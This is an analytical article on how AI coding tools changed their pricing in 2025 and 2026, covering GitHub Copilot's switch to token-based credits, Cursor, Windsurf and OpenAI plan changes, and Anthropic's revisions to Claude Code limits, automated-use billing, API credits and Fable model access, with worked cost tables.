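The April measures were a stopgap, and a week later, on 27 April, GitHub announced that it would move every Copilot plan to usage-based billing on 1 June (Foley, 2026, *GitHub Copilot to Move to Usage-Based Pricing in June*). GitHub said that a quick question and an agent session of several hours could cost the user the same amount, and that it had absorbed much of the cost of the long sessions.

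Under the new system, Copilot deducts the cost of each piece of work from a monthly allowance of AI credits. It multiplies the input, output and cached tokens by the model's published rates and charges one credit for each cent, according to GitHub's *Usage-based billing for individuals*. The short suggestions that complete a line of code still use no credits on paid plans. Unused credits expire at the end of the calendar month.

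At Sonnet 4.6's list price, usage would cost $2.21 a month for a light user who asks ten chat questions on each of 21 working days. It would cost $51.53 for a heavy user who instead runs two cached 40-step sessions a day. If each session starts with one prompt, the old system would count 210 requests for the light user and only 42 for the heavy user, even though the heavy user's work costs more than 20 times as much.

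GitHub kept its prices and at first set the credits equal to them, so the $10 plan would include $10 of usage. Subscribers would in effect prepay for their usage. They would pay list price overall if they used more than the plan's price, and more than list price if they used less.

Users asked whether the credits would last, and GitHub revised the terms before they took effect. It added a "flex allotment" of $5 to Pro and $31 to Pro+, and created a $100 plan called Max with $200 of usage. Subscribers who use their full allowance now get that usage at a third off list price on Pro and half off on Max. GitHub promised never to change the base credits, but it can change the flex allotment as model prices and efficiency change, so it can cut the usage included in Pro by a third without changing the advertised price.

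The next table applies the revised terms to both users and to a third who runs six sessions a day. It assumes that GitHub charges Anthropic's list price for Sonnet and lets each user buy as much extra usage as they need.

| User | Monthly usage at list price | Credits used | Pays on Pro | Pays on Pro+ | Pays on Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten questions a day | $2.21 | About 220 | $10 | $39 | $100 |
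| Two sessions a day | $51.53 | About 5,150 | $46.53 | $39 | $100 |
| Six sessions a day | $154.60 | About 15,460 | $149.60 | $123.60 | $100 |

Pro is the cheapest plan for up to $44 of usage, Pro+ for $44 to $131, and Max for anything above that. The third user would have done much better with Anthropic's $20 plan, which could supply an estimated $258 of usage a month if the weekly limit allowed it.

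Annual subscribers stayed on request-based pricing until their year ran out, but on 1 June GitHub raised the multipliers that determine how many premium requests each of their prompts uses. If a model's multiplier doubled, the requests a customer had already paid for would cover half as many prompts to that model. Annual subscribers could switch to a monthly plan and receive credit for the unused part of the year.

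GitHub's business plans also stayed at $19 or $39 per user, with the same amount in credits. Companies could pool the credits, so ten people on the $19 plan shared $190. If nine of them used $5 each and the tenth used $100, the company would owe nothing extra, instead of the $81 it would owe with separate allowances. GitHub raised existing customers' credits to $30 and $70 per user for June, July and August. In September the credits fell back to $19 and $39, a drop of more than a third.

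### Copilot after 1 June

Soon after the change, some subscribers reported using up a month's credits in a day, and others in a few hours, according to *Combien coûte l'IA*, an article on the French developer site Developpez. Ordinary use could do this, because the $15 of usage in Pro covers 12 of the cached Sonnet sessions but only two without caching. GitHub's notices do not include what an average subscriber paid, so it is unclear how often credits ran out this quickly.

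The complaints were partly about unpredictability. Rob Sanfilippo, an analyst quoted by Foley, had warned in April that credits depend on factors that are hard to predict and control, such as the number of tokens processed. Under the old system, subscribers could count their prompts. Charlie Dai of the research firm Forrester told The Next Web that companies should evaluate coding tools as metered infrastructure. Companies can do that with budgets, which GitHub let managers set for each employee, but budgets are less useful to students and hobbyists.

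GitHub's chief technology officer, Vladimir Fedorov, told staff on 24 June that June was the best month in the company's history, according to IT之家's *Copilot切换按量计费拉动需求，6月GitHub创史上最佳月度业绩* (2026). He said usage had jumped after the billing change but gave no figures. He also saw no need for a large price rise.

It is hard to tell from this how individual subscribers reacted. Business customers had promotional credits to use up that month, and GitHub had promised to loosen its limits once the new billing began. According to the same report, GitHub had suffered dozens of large outages in 2026 because of growing usage, and Microsoft had turned to Amazon, its main cloud rival, for more computing power. Billing by use charged heavy users for what they consumed, but it evidently did not reduce their use enough to end the shortage.

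On 1 June, GitHub still had sign-ups closed and offered Max only as an upgrade. It began reopening them to individuals on 17 June, after a pause of about eight weeks (*Copilot individual plan sign-ups are reopening*, 2026). On 28 August, GitHub (2026) announced that businesses paying by credit card or PayPal could sign up again from 1 September, but would now have to pay for each seat before its user got access.

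Billing by use created a new risk for GitHub that customers would run up charges and then fail to pay. In June, it warned that it might cap an individual's extra spending based on their billing history and whether they had verified their account. Subscribers who reached the cap could pay what they owed and continue. The rule on paying for seats in advance probably has the same purpose, since GitHub introduced it together with stricter checks on new accounts.

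In September GitHub's documentation still listed the June prices and allowances. It limited free and student users to models that Copilot chose for them.

### Cursor and Windsurf had already stopped counting requests

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, made a similar change a year before GitHub, moving individual subscribers to billing based on API prices by the summer of 2025. The change surprised some of them, and Cursor offered refunds for unexpected usage between 16 June and 4 July (Willison, 2025). Willison thought the change might mark the end of investors' money paying for users' tokens. GitHub tried to prevent such surprises. In early May it began showing customers what their current usage would cost under the new billing.

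Cursor (2025) then extended usage-based billing to its Teams plan, for renewals after 15 September 2025. It argued that it had been charging too much for quick questions and too little for large tasks. Each user got $20 of agent usage, priced at the model's list price plus a fee of 25 cents per million tokens. The 40-step session involves 2.42 million tokens, so if the fee applies to cached tokens, it adds 60 cents to a list price of $1.23, and the $20 covers about 11 sessions instead of 16.

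Cursor changed the Teams plan again in 2026, this time in customers' favour. It raised the usage limits and added a Premium seat for heavy users, starting 1 July for renewals, according to a summary in Plushcap's *Improvements to Teams Pricing*. It also split each allowance into one part for its own models and one for other companies' models, which lets people use Cursor's Composer 2.5 at a lower cost.

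Until March 2026, Windsurf, a similar editor, cost $15 a month for 500 prompt credits, or $30 per user for teams, according to *Windsurf Pricing* by Verdent, a competitor. A subscriber could use 400 of the credits on the first day. Cognition, which owns Windsurf, announced in *Introducing our new Windsurf pricing plans* that daily and weekly allowances would replace the credits on 19 March. The new prices were $20 for Pro and $40 per user for Teams, both a third higher. Subscribers could buy extra usage at API prices.

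Cognition explained that simple and complex requests had cost the same number of credits, so users were afraid to spend credits on quick questions and crammed several jobs into one prompt. Charging per request therefore encouraged long sessions, which cost the most to serve. Willison at first thought Copilot was the only coding agent that charged this way, but corrected himself when he learned about Windsurf.

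When Cognition raised prices, it let existing subscribers keep their old price indefinitely and gave them a free week to try the quotas, after which they could cancel and ask for a partial refund.

Windsurf also introduced a $200 Max plan, but it was poor value compared with its rivals' $200 plans. Cognition estimated that Pro users could send 7 to 27 messages a day to the strongest models, and Max users 42 to 170. Max cost ten times as much as Pro for about six times the usage, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's $200 plans then offered 20 times the usage of their $20 plans, at least over five hours. By late September, Amplifying, a site that tracks AI agents, listed Windsurf as Devin Desktop, with individual plans still priced from $20 to $200.

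### OpenAI adds more expensive plans

OpenAI began by adding a $100 tier between its existing plans on 9 April. The new tier included five times the Codex usage of the $20 Plus plan, according to the announcement quoted by Thurrott. OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* shows that early subscribers got double that amount until the end of May. Anthropic already charged $100 for Max 5x and had just stopped subscribers from using their plans with outside agents. The Next Web (2026) wrote that most coverage treated OpenAI's plan as a direct response to Anthropic.

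When OpenAI announced the $100 Pro plan, it also changed the $20 Plus plan. The Tech Outlook reported in *OpenAI introduces a new $100/month Pro tier* that OpenAI had "rebalanced" Plus to support more sessions over the week instead of longer ones in a single day. The new $100 plan was for people who wanted those longer sessions. VentureBeat noticed that the Codex limits on OpenAI's pricing page were now lower. So OpenAI had already made Plus less useful for a long day's work when it promised, less than two weeks later, to keep Codex on the plan.

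OpenAI had also moved toward billing by the token. Subscribers who reach their limits can buy credits to keep working. Until 2 April, OpenAI priced credits by the average message. It then began switching to pricing based on the tokens each customer uses.

In September, OpenAI closed the $200 plan to new subscribers because of demand for GPT-6 Astra. According to Osmonbekov, Sottiaux said this plan put the most strain on OpenAI's systems. OpenAI also blocked upgrades to the plan, whereas GitHub had let its subscribers upgrade during its pause. OpenAI had previously closed its $20 plan in November 2023, when a developer conference caused a surge in use.

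ChatGPT's $200 Pro plan reopened on 30 September with about half its former allowance, measured at API prices. OpenAI argued that subscribers would lose less than that suggests, because its newer GPT-6 Sol and Luna models were cheaper and it would not bring back the five-hour limit on this plan (Keverenge, 2026, *ChatGPT's $200 Pro plan is finally coming back*). A subscriber who keeps using the same model at the same price gets about half as many tokens as before, and would have to switch to a model at half the price to make up the difference.

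Existing $200 subscribers kept the old allowance for another month. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* sets the cut-off at 29 October and says those affected would get an email.

On 29 September OpenAI also launched a $500 plan with its fastest speed setting, Ultrafast, which uses eight times as much of the plan's allowance as the standard setting for the same work (Constantin, 2026, *‘A new renaissance of creativity’*).

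By December, OpenAI's paid plans for regular coding cost $20, $100, $200 and $500, and Codex was still included in the free plan and an $8 plan. OpenAI had just stopped undercounting some Codex requests. Gupta reported that the company had not said whether it would also deduct the missed requests from subscribers' allowances.

### Who moved to billing by use

| Company | Date | Change | Stated reason |
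|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Renewals after 15 September 2025 | Teams usage priced at list price plus a fee, with $20 included per user | Old prices overcharged simple requests and undercharged difficult ones |
| Windsurf | 19 March 2026 | Quotas replace credits; Pro rises from $15 to $20 and Teams from $30 to $40 for new customers; $200 plan added | Credits cost the same for simple and complex requests |
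| OpenAI | 9 April 2026 | $100 plan added; Plus usage spread over the week | Growing use of Codex |
| GitHub | 20 April 2026 | Sign-ups closed, limits tightened, Opus removed from Pro | Agents use far more computing than the plans allowed for |
| GitHub | 1 June 2026 | Credits based on tokens replace premium requests | GitHub could not go on absorbing the cost of long sessions |
| Cursor | Renewals from 1 July 2026 | Higher Teams limits, Premium seat, separate allowance for its own models | Supporting heavy use of agents and helping managers control costs |
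| OpenAI | 10 September 2026 | $200 plan closed to new subscribers | Not enough capacity for GPT-6 Astra |
| OpenAI | 30 September 2026 | $200 plan reopened with about half the allowance | Cheaper and more efficient models |

GitHub and Cursor moved furthest toward billing by use, and both depend heavily on other companies' models. When a Copilot subscriber runs Opus, GitHub presumably has to pay Anthropic for the tokens, although Microsoft's size may earn it a discount. Even Copilot's most generous plan includes usage worth only twice its price.

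OpenAI and Anthropic run their own models, so they can afford to include usage worth many times the monthly fee at list price, at least while they have spare chips.

Cursor and Windsurf also set more generous limits for their own models. Cursor gave Composer a separate allowance, and Windsurf let subscribers who had used up their quota keep using Cognition's SWE-1.5 for free. If this explanation is right, Anthropic was under less pressure than GitHub to give up flat prices for individuals, and testing the removal of a feature was a milder step than the one GitHub had to take.

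### GitHub's announcement compared with Anthropic's silence

Willison (2026) wrote about GitHub's changes in *Changes to GitHub Copilot Individual plans*, the day after Anthropic's test. He first noted that GitHub, unlike Anthropic, had published an official announcement. His one complaint was that the announcement did not make clear which products it covered. Another writer had counted 75 Microsoft products named Copilot, 15 of them with "GitHub Copilot" in the title, and Willison had to work out from the plans page which ones GitHub meant.

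GitHub explained its changes more clearly than Anthropic did. Copilot subscribers could read what had changed and why, and could claim a refund, while Claude subscribers spent the afternoon comparing screenshots. But GitHub also took more away. Copilot Pro subscribers lost Opus and some of their usage on the day they heard about it, whereas Anthropic's test left existing subscribers' plans unchanged.

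GitHub still received complaints despite its announcement. In the notice, it acknowledged that users were already frustrated with its limits. Its billing plan a week later raised enough doubts that GitHub increased the allowances, and in June users complained again about how fast the allowances ran out. Most of these objections were to the terms, which a clear notice can do little to address.

GitHub also had less reason than Anthropic to fear that unhappy customers would leave. Anthropic's $20 subscribers could quickly switch to Codex, while an employer that already pays GitHub for hosting has some reason to keep buying Copilot. Faisal Kawoosa, an analyst at the research firm Techarc, told The Next Web that "a developer can live without an email ID, but not a GitHub account." He may have overstated GitHub's hold on programmers, since they can cancel Copilot and keep their code on GitHub.

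The two companies were also trying to learn different things. GitHub had told everyone its terms, so it could not measure how many new customers would pay more, as it could have with an A/B test. But its preview bills let customers work out what they would pay under the new system. Their questions led GitHub to raise the allowance on its Pro plan by half before anyone had paid under the new terms.

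## What Anthropic did with its plans after April 2026

Claude Code stayed on the public list of Pro features after the April test. A 22 August snapshot on ChangeRadar's AI price-tracking page, *Claude · Anthropic*, lists Claude Code under Pro at $20 a month. In late November, Anthropic still listed it under Pro, and also under the $100 and $200 plans, now called Max and Ultra. None of the three prices had changed since April. During that time, Anthropic changed how much work the plans covered and which models they included, and it nearly changed how it charged for automated use.

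### Weekly limits from May to September

On 13 May, a week after doubling Claude Code's five-hour limits, Anthropic raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50% for Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise plans. The limits for chat and Cowork stayed the same.

The increase was a temporary promotion, due to end on 13 July according to gihyo.jp (2026), a Japanese technology site. Anthropic first postponed the end to 19 July, according to its page *Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion*. On 18 July, it extended the promotion to 19 August and retitled the page *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion*. It later changed the date on that page to 31 August.

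On 29 August, Anthropic extended the promotion a last time, to 14 September. It announced that from that day the standard weekly limits would be permanently 25% higher than before the promotion (Saini, 2026, *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans*).

The new limit is 25% higher than the old one but about 17% lower than the promotional limit that subscribers had all summer. Someone who could run 20 coding sessions a week in early May could run 30 during the promotion and 25 after it.

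Anthropic itself disclosed the 17% reduction. Without the permanent increase, the limits would have returned to their earlier, lower level. But people who subscribed in June had never had that lower limit, so they saw only a reduction. The company said it had based the new level on how much Claude Code capacity it could sustainably provide. It did not publish the limits in tokens, so subscribers could compare them only with earlier limits of unknown size.

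The five-hour limits grew more than the weekly ones, so a heavy user now reaches the weekly limit after fewer busy sessions. The table uses a hypothetical subscriber who, before May, could fill eight five-hour windows before using up the weekly limit. It leaves out the tighter peak-hour limits of the spring and includes the doubling of 6 May, which is assumed to still apply.

| Period in 2026 | Five-hour limit | Weekly limit | Full windows that use up the week |
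|---|---|---|---|
| Before 6 May | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 6–12 May | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 13 May to 13 September | 2 | 1.5 | 6 |
| From 14 September | 2 | 1.25 | 5 |

This subscriber can do 25% more work in a week than in April, but can reach the weekly limit after five full five-hour windows instead of eight. The change suits people who program in long bursts. People who used to rely on the five-hour limit to pace themselves now have to watch the weekly one.

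### The plan to charge separately for automated use

On the day it raised the weekly limits, Anthropic also announced that from 15 June those limits would no longer cover automated use. A separate monthly credit would pay for it instead. According to gihyo.jp, the change applied to:

- programs that a subscriber writes with the Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building on Claude Code;
- claude -p, a command that gives Claude Code one instruction and lets it run without further input, so that a script can start it;
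- Claude Code GitHub Actions, which run the agent automatically on projects stored on GitHub;
- outside apps built on the SDK that people use with their Claude subscription.

People who typed their instructions into Claude Code itself would stay on the ordinary limits.

The credit equaled the price of the plan ($20 for Pro, $100 for Max 5x and $200 for Max 20x), and Anthropic would deduct usage from it at API list prices. GitHub was about to introduce much the same system for everything its Copilot agents did, but Anthropic proposed it only for automated work. Subscribers would have to claim the credit once, and any unused amount would expire each month, according to Digital Applied (2026). When the credit ran out, requests would stop unless the subscriber had turned on paid usage credits.

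The Decoder's *Claude subscriptions get separate budgets for programmatic use* noted that the credit sounded like a bonus, and for light users it would have been. At Sonnet 4.6's list price, one cached 40-step session a week costs about $5 a month. A Pro subscriber who automated that much would have paid nothing extra and kept the whole ordinary allowance for other work. A subscriber who ran a session every night would have used up the credit after 16 nights.

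The heaviest users could have lost most of their usage. The Pro subscriber in the earlier example, who used $258 of tokens a month at list price, could run about 210 of these sessions. If all of that work was automated, the $20 credit would have covered 16.

Developers made similar estimates. Zed, which makes a code editor of the same name, told its users that subscriptions had subsidised agents, giving them roughly 15 to 30 times as much usage as the same money bought through the API. *Anthropic Meters Programmatic Usage, Mythos Cracks Cyber Ranges & Pocock Re-Grills*, a digest of developers' posts, quoted two other developers. Matt Pocock, who teaches programming and had built a framework around claude -p, called the plan a tenfold cut "disguised as a monthly bonus". Theo Browne put the cut at 40-fold for users of T3 Code, his interface for coding agents. The ratio depends on how much of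 the allowance a person had been using, so each of these figures could be correct for some users.

Pocock accepted that "no subsidy lasts forever" and thanked Anthropic for being clear, but said it was time to try Codex. Browne, who had built T3 Code on the Agent SDK, was angrier and felt he was losing out "despite us doing everything right". He offered to donate $10 to open-source projects for each cancelled Claude subscription, up to $20,000. Willison thought the plan would damage Anthropic's reputation.

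Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, objected that the policy redefined "interactive" to mean using Anthropic's own software. Someone who typed every instruction by hand in Zed would have paid from the credit, because Zed connects to Claude Code from outside. A job left running unattended in Anthropic's terminal program would have stayed on the subscription, even if it used far more computing power.

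Howard's point weakens the argument that the plan was a way to match price to cost. Anthropic may have drawn the line where it did because it can tell which program sent a request more easily than whether a person is watching. But the line also favoured Anthropic's own apps over competing ones, and the company had already excluded OpenClaw from its subscriptions in April.

### The halt on 15 June

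Anthropic called off the change on the day it was due to take effect. In *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*, it wrote that it had "paused" the change and that automated use would still count toward the subscription limits, but it gave no reason there. *Anthropic hits pause on Claude Agent SDK billing change for now* described the relief as probably temporary, since the company had not said when a revised plan might appear.

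Two obvious possible reasons are unhappy developers and competition from Codex. A third is that Anthropic was less short of compute than when it drew up the plan, because the SpaceX chips were due within a month of 6 May. None of the three explains why it waited until the last day.

This was Anthropic's second retreat over subscriptions in two months. Customers had to discover the April change themselves, but this time Anthropic had announced the new terms in May through its developer account on X, given 33 days' notice and planned to email eligible subscribers on 8 June with instructions for claiming the credit. This was much closer to what Avasare had promised in April.

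The notice also gave opponents a month to work out what they would lose and say so publicly. The proposal covered existing customers on every paid plan, while the April test was meant for 2% of new customers, so many more people had a reason to complain. They were also objecting to published terms, and Anthropic could not answer them by correcting a page.

*Anthropic "pauses" token-based billing for its Claude Agent SDK* described the late halt as abrupt. Developers who had spent the month moving scripts to an API account or another company's agent had done unnecessary work, while those who ignored the announcement were unaffected. That makes it a little harder for Anthropic to get people to prepare for the next change.

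### The API credits that followed in October

On 7 October, Anthropic introduced monthly credits of the same size for Max subscribers, this time without removing any existing benefits. Automated use still counts toward the ordinary limits when a subscriber signs in with a Claude plan, and the credits are extra money to spend on Anthropic's API. Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans* states that Pro subscribers do not get them.

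| | Plan for 15 June, later halted | In force since 7 October |
|---|---|---|
| Agent SDK and claude -p, signed in with a Claude plan | Paid from the credit at API list prices | Count toward the usage limits |
| Credit on Pro | $20 a month | None |
| Credit on the $100 plan | $100 a month | $100 a month |
| Credit on the $200 plan | $200 a month | $200 a month |
| Uses of the credit | Agent SDK, claude -p, GitHub Actions and apps built on the SDK | The API, Anthropic's hosted agents, and the SDK or claude -p with an API key |

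Pro subscribers who automate a lot are better off than under the May plan, because their ordinary allowance is probably worth much more than the $20 credit. Those who automate only a little would have gained from the credit and now won't get it.

To get the credits, a subscriber has to link the plan to an API account, and new customers must wait seven days before claiming them. Unused credits expire at the end of each billing cycle. The credits don't cover ordinary interactive work in Claude Code, so a Max subscriber who reaches the weekly limit can't use the $100 to continue the session.

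The offer is generous to people who already pay for the API. A developer who spends $100 a month on the API can subscribe to Max, use the credit to cover the API bill and in effect get the subscription free. According to 新智元's *Claude突然白送500刀* (2026), a Chinese report, $100 buys five million tokens of output from Opus 5.5. If serving customers still costs Anthropic about 15 cents per dollar of list price, as it did on average in the first half of the year, a fully used $100 credit costs the company only about $15, and many subscribers will never claim it.

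It is still unclear whether outside apps can use subscription limits. Anthropic's June notice of the pause said they still could, but its October update mentioned only the SDK and claude -p. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* tells developers who build products on Claude to use API keys and bars them from offering a Claude login in their own apps. 新智元 reported that Max subscribers can spend the monthly credit in any outside tool that accepts an API key. Pro subscribers have to buy API usage separately.

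### How Fable came to separate Pro from Max

The clearest difference between the $20 and $100 plans is now access to Fable, Anthropic's strongest public models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, Max and Ultra subscribers can spend up to half of their weekly limit on Fable at no extra charge. Pro subscribers pay for every Fable request with usage credits, even if they have used none of their weekly limit.

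Before this division, Anthropic included Fable 5 in every paid plan. When it released the model on 9 June, it intended to include it until 22 June and charge usage credits from the next day, according to Claude 5's *Claude Fable 5 Free Through June 22*. It then let the included period run until 19 July. Android Authority remarked that users had found it hard to keep up with all the changes.

Tech2's *Claude Fable 5 access changes from July 20* reported that Anthropic had planned to move all subscribers to credits. The terms that took effect on 20 July moved only Pro subscribers and holders of standard Team seats, while Max subscribers and holders of the more expensive Team seats could keep using the model within their limits. Anthropic said that demand had been hard to predict and that it had introduced the model in stages while it secured more computing power.

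Anthropic offered Pro subscribers a one-time credit of $100, equal to five months' subscription. Its *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion* gave them until 2 August to claim the credit and until 17 September to spend it, on Fable or any other model. Claiming it also turned on usage credits for the account, and subscribers without a payment method on file had to add one. Anthropic charged them nothing unless they later bought more credits, which would then take very little effort.

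ChangeRadar's August snapshot makes it possible to work out how far the credit went. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, with $12.50 for storing text and $1 for rereading it. The 40-step session from earlier would cost:

- **Storing 60,000 tokens:** $0.75.
- **Rereading them 39 times:** $2.34.
- **Writing 20,000 tokens:** $1.00.

That comes to $4.09 a session, so the $100 credit covered about 24 sessions. The Max plan costs $80 a month more than Pro, and $80 pays for just under 20 sessions. Anyone who runs a Fable session every working day is therefore slightly better off on Max, if half of its weekly limit is enough for the work. Max also includes five times as much usage of other models as Pro.

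Half the weekly limit covers fewer sessions with Fable than with other models, because Fable uses up the allowance faster, at a rate Anthropic has not published. If the rate follows list price, as it seemed to for Opus in 2025, a Fable 5 session uses 3.3 times as much of the allowance as a Sonnet 4.6 session. At that rate, a Max subscriber who could run 100 Sonnet sessions in a week could instead run 15 with Fable and 50 with Sonnet. The Fable share is also a maximum, so a subscriber who has already used 70% of the week's allowance on other models has only 30% left for Fable.

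Anthropic has kept these terms for each new version. When Fable 5.1 came out, Pro subscribers could see it in the model menu with a "New" badge but had to pay extra to use it, as Notebookcheck's *Claude Fable 5.1 is not included in your Pro subscription* pointed out. Fable 5.2 has the same terms, except that Anthropic gave eligible subscribers some extra usage for a limited time after launch.

Commercially, this resembles the April test. Pro subscribers used something valuable for almost six weeks, and then the cheapest flat price that included it became $100. If Anthropic wanted to give people a reason to upgrade, it does so each time a new version of Fable appears in the menu.

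It was still a much milder step than removing Claude Code. Anthropic had presented Fable's place in the Pro plan as temporary from the start, whereas Claude Code had been a standard feature for ten months. Pro subscribers kept Claude Code and the other models, and could buy small amounts of Fable without moving to Max. The step also had a precedent, since Pro did not include Opus 4 in Claude Code when the tool joined the plan in 2025. Students can follow a Claude Code course on the $20 plan, which is what Willison had asked for, as long as the course does not need the strongest model.

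### Ultra and the end of its five-hour limit

On 30 October, Anthropic renamed Max 5x as Max and Max 20x as Ultra. It kept the prices at $100 and $200 and did not change the weekly limits, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026). Existing subscribers moved to the new names automatically.

Anthropic removed the five-hour limit for verified Ultra accounts. 林's (2026) *Claude更名Ultra，已驗證帳號取消五小時額度限制* explains that Anthropic verifies accounts automatically, using their history, payment records and other signs. Confirming a phone number at checkout is a separate step and does not lift the limit. Once an account is verified, the bar for the current session disappears from its usage settings. Most existing subscribers qualified at once, but newer accounts may have to wait, and Anthropic has not said how long.

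The company said it added the check because of fraud and abuse. Without a five-hour limit, someone who paid with a stolen card could use a whole week's allowance in one sitting, before the bank cancelled the payment. The temporary limit presumably reduces how much Anthropic can lose that way.

An honest subscriber can use up the weekly allowance just as fast. Ultra users who run several agents on Monday no longer have to stop at lunchtime, but they may have no allowance left by Tuesday. The change helps people who work in bursts, but not those who already used their full allowance every week.

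It also suggests that Anthropic had become less worried about short peaks in demand, at least from this group, since the five-hour limit was its main tool for restraining them in March. Competition is another likely reason, as OpenAI had reopened its own $200 plan a month earlier without a five-hour limit.

The new names dropped the misleading "20x", which had described only a five-hour window. Anthropic now advertises Ultra as ten times Pro's weekly usage and Max as five times, the figure also given in its *What is the Max plan?*. Weekly usage is therefore exactly proportional to price, so a subscriber who moves from Pro to Max gets no bulk discount. The higher plans also include Fable, the API credits and, on Ultra, the freedom to use the week's allowance at any speed.

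### What $20, $100 and $200 buy now

On all three plans, usage credits bought before 7 December 2026 never expire, but those bought on or after that date will generally expire after 12 months, according to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*. This matters most to Pro subscribers who buy credits for occasional use of Fable, because Anthropic does not normally refund unspent credits.

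The table shows the terms at the beginning of December 2026.

| | Pro | Max | Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $20 a month or $200 a year | $100 a month | $200 a month |
| Claude Code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usage per five hours | More than Free | 5 times Pro | No limit for verified accounts |
| Usage per week | More than Free | 5 times Pro | 10 times Pro |
| Fable models | Only with usage credits | Up to half the weekly limit | Up to half the weekly limit |
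| Agent SDK and claude -p, signed in with the plan | Within the usage limits | Within the usage limits | Within the usage limits |
| Monthly API credits | None | $100 | $200 |
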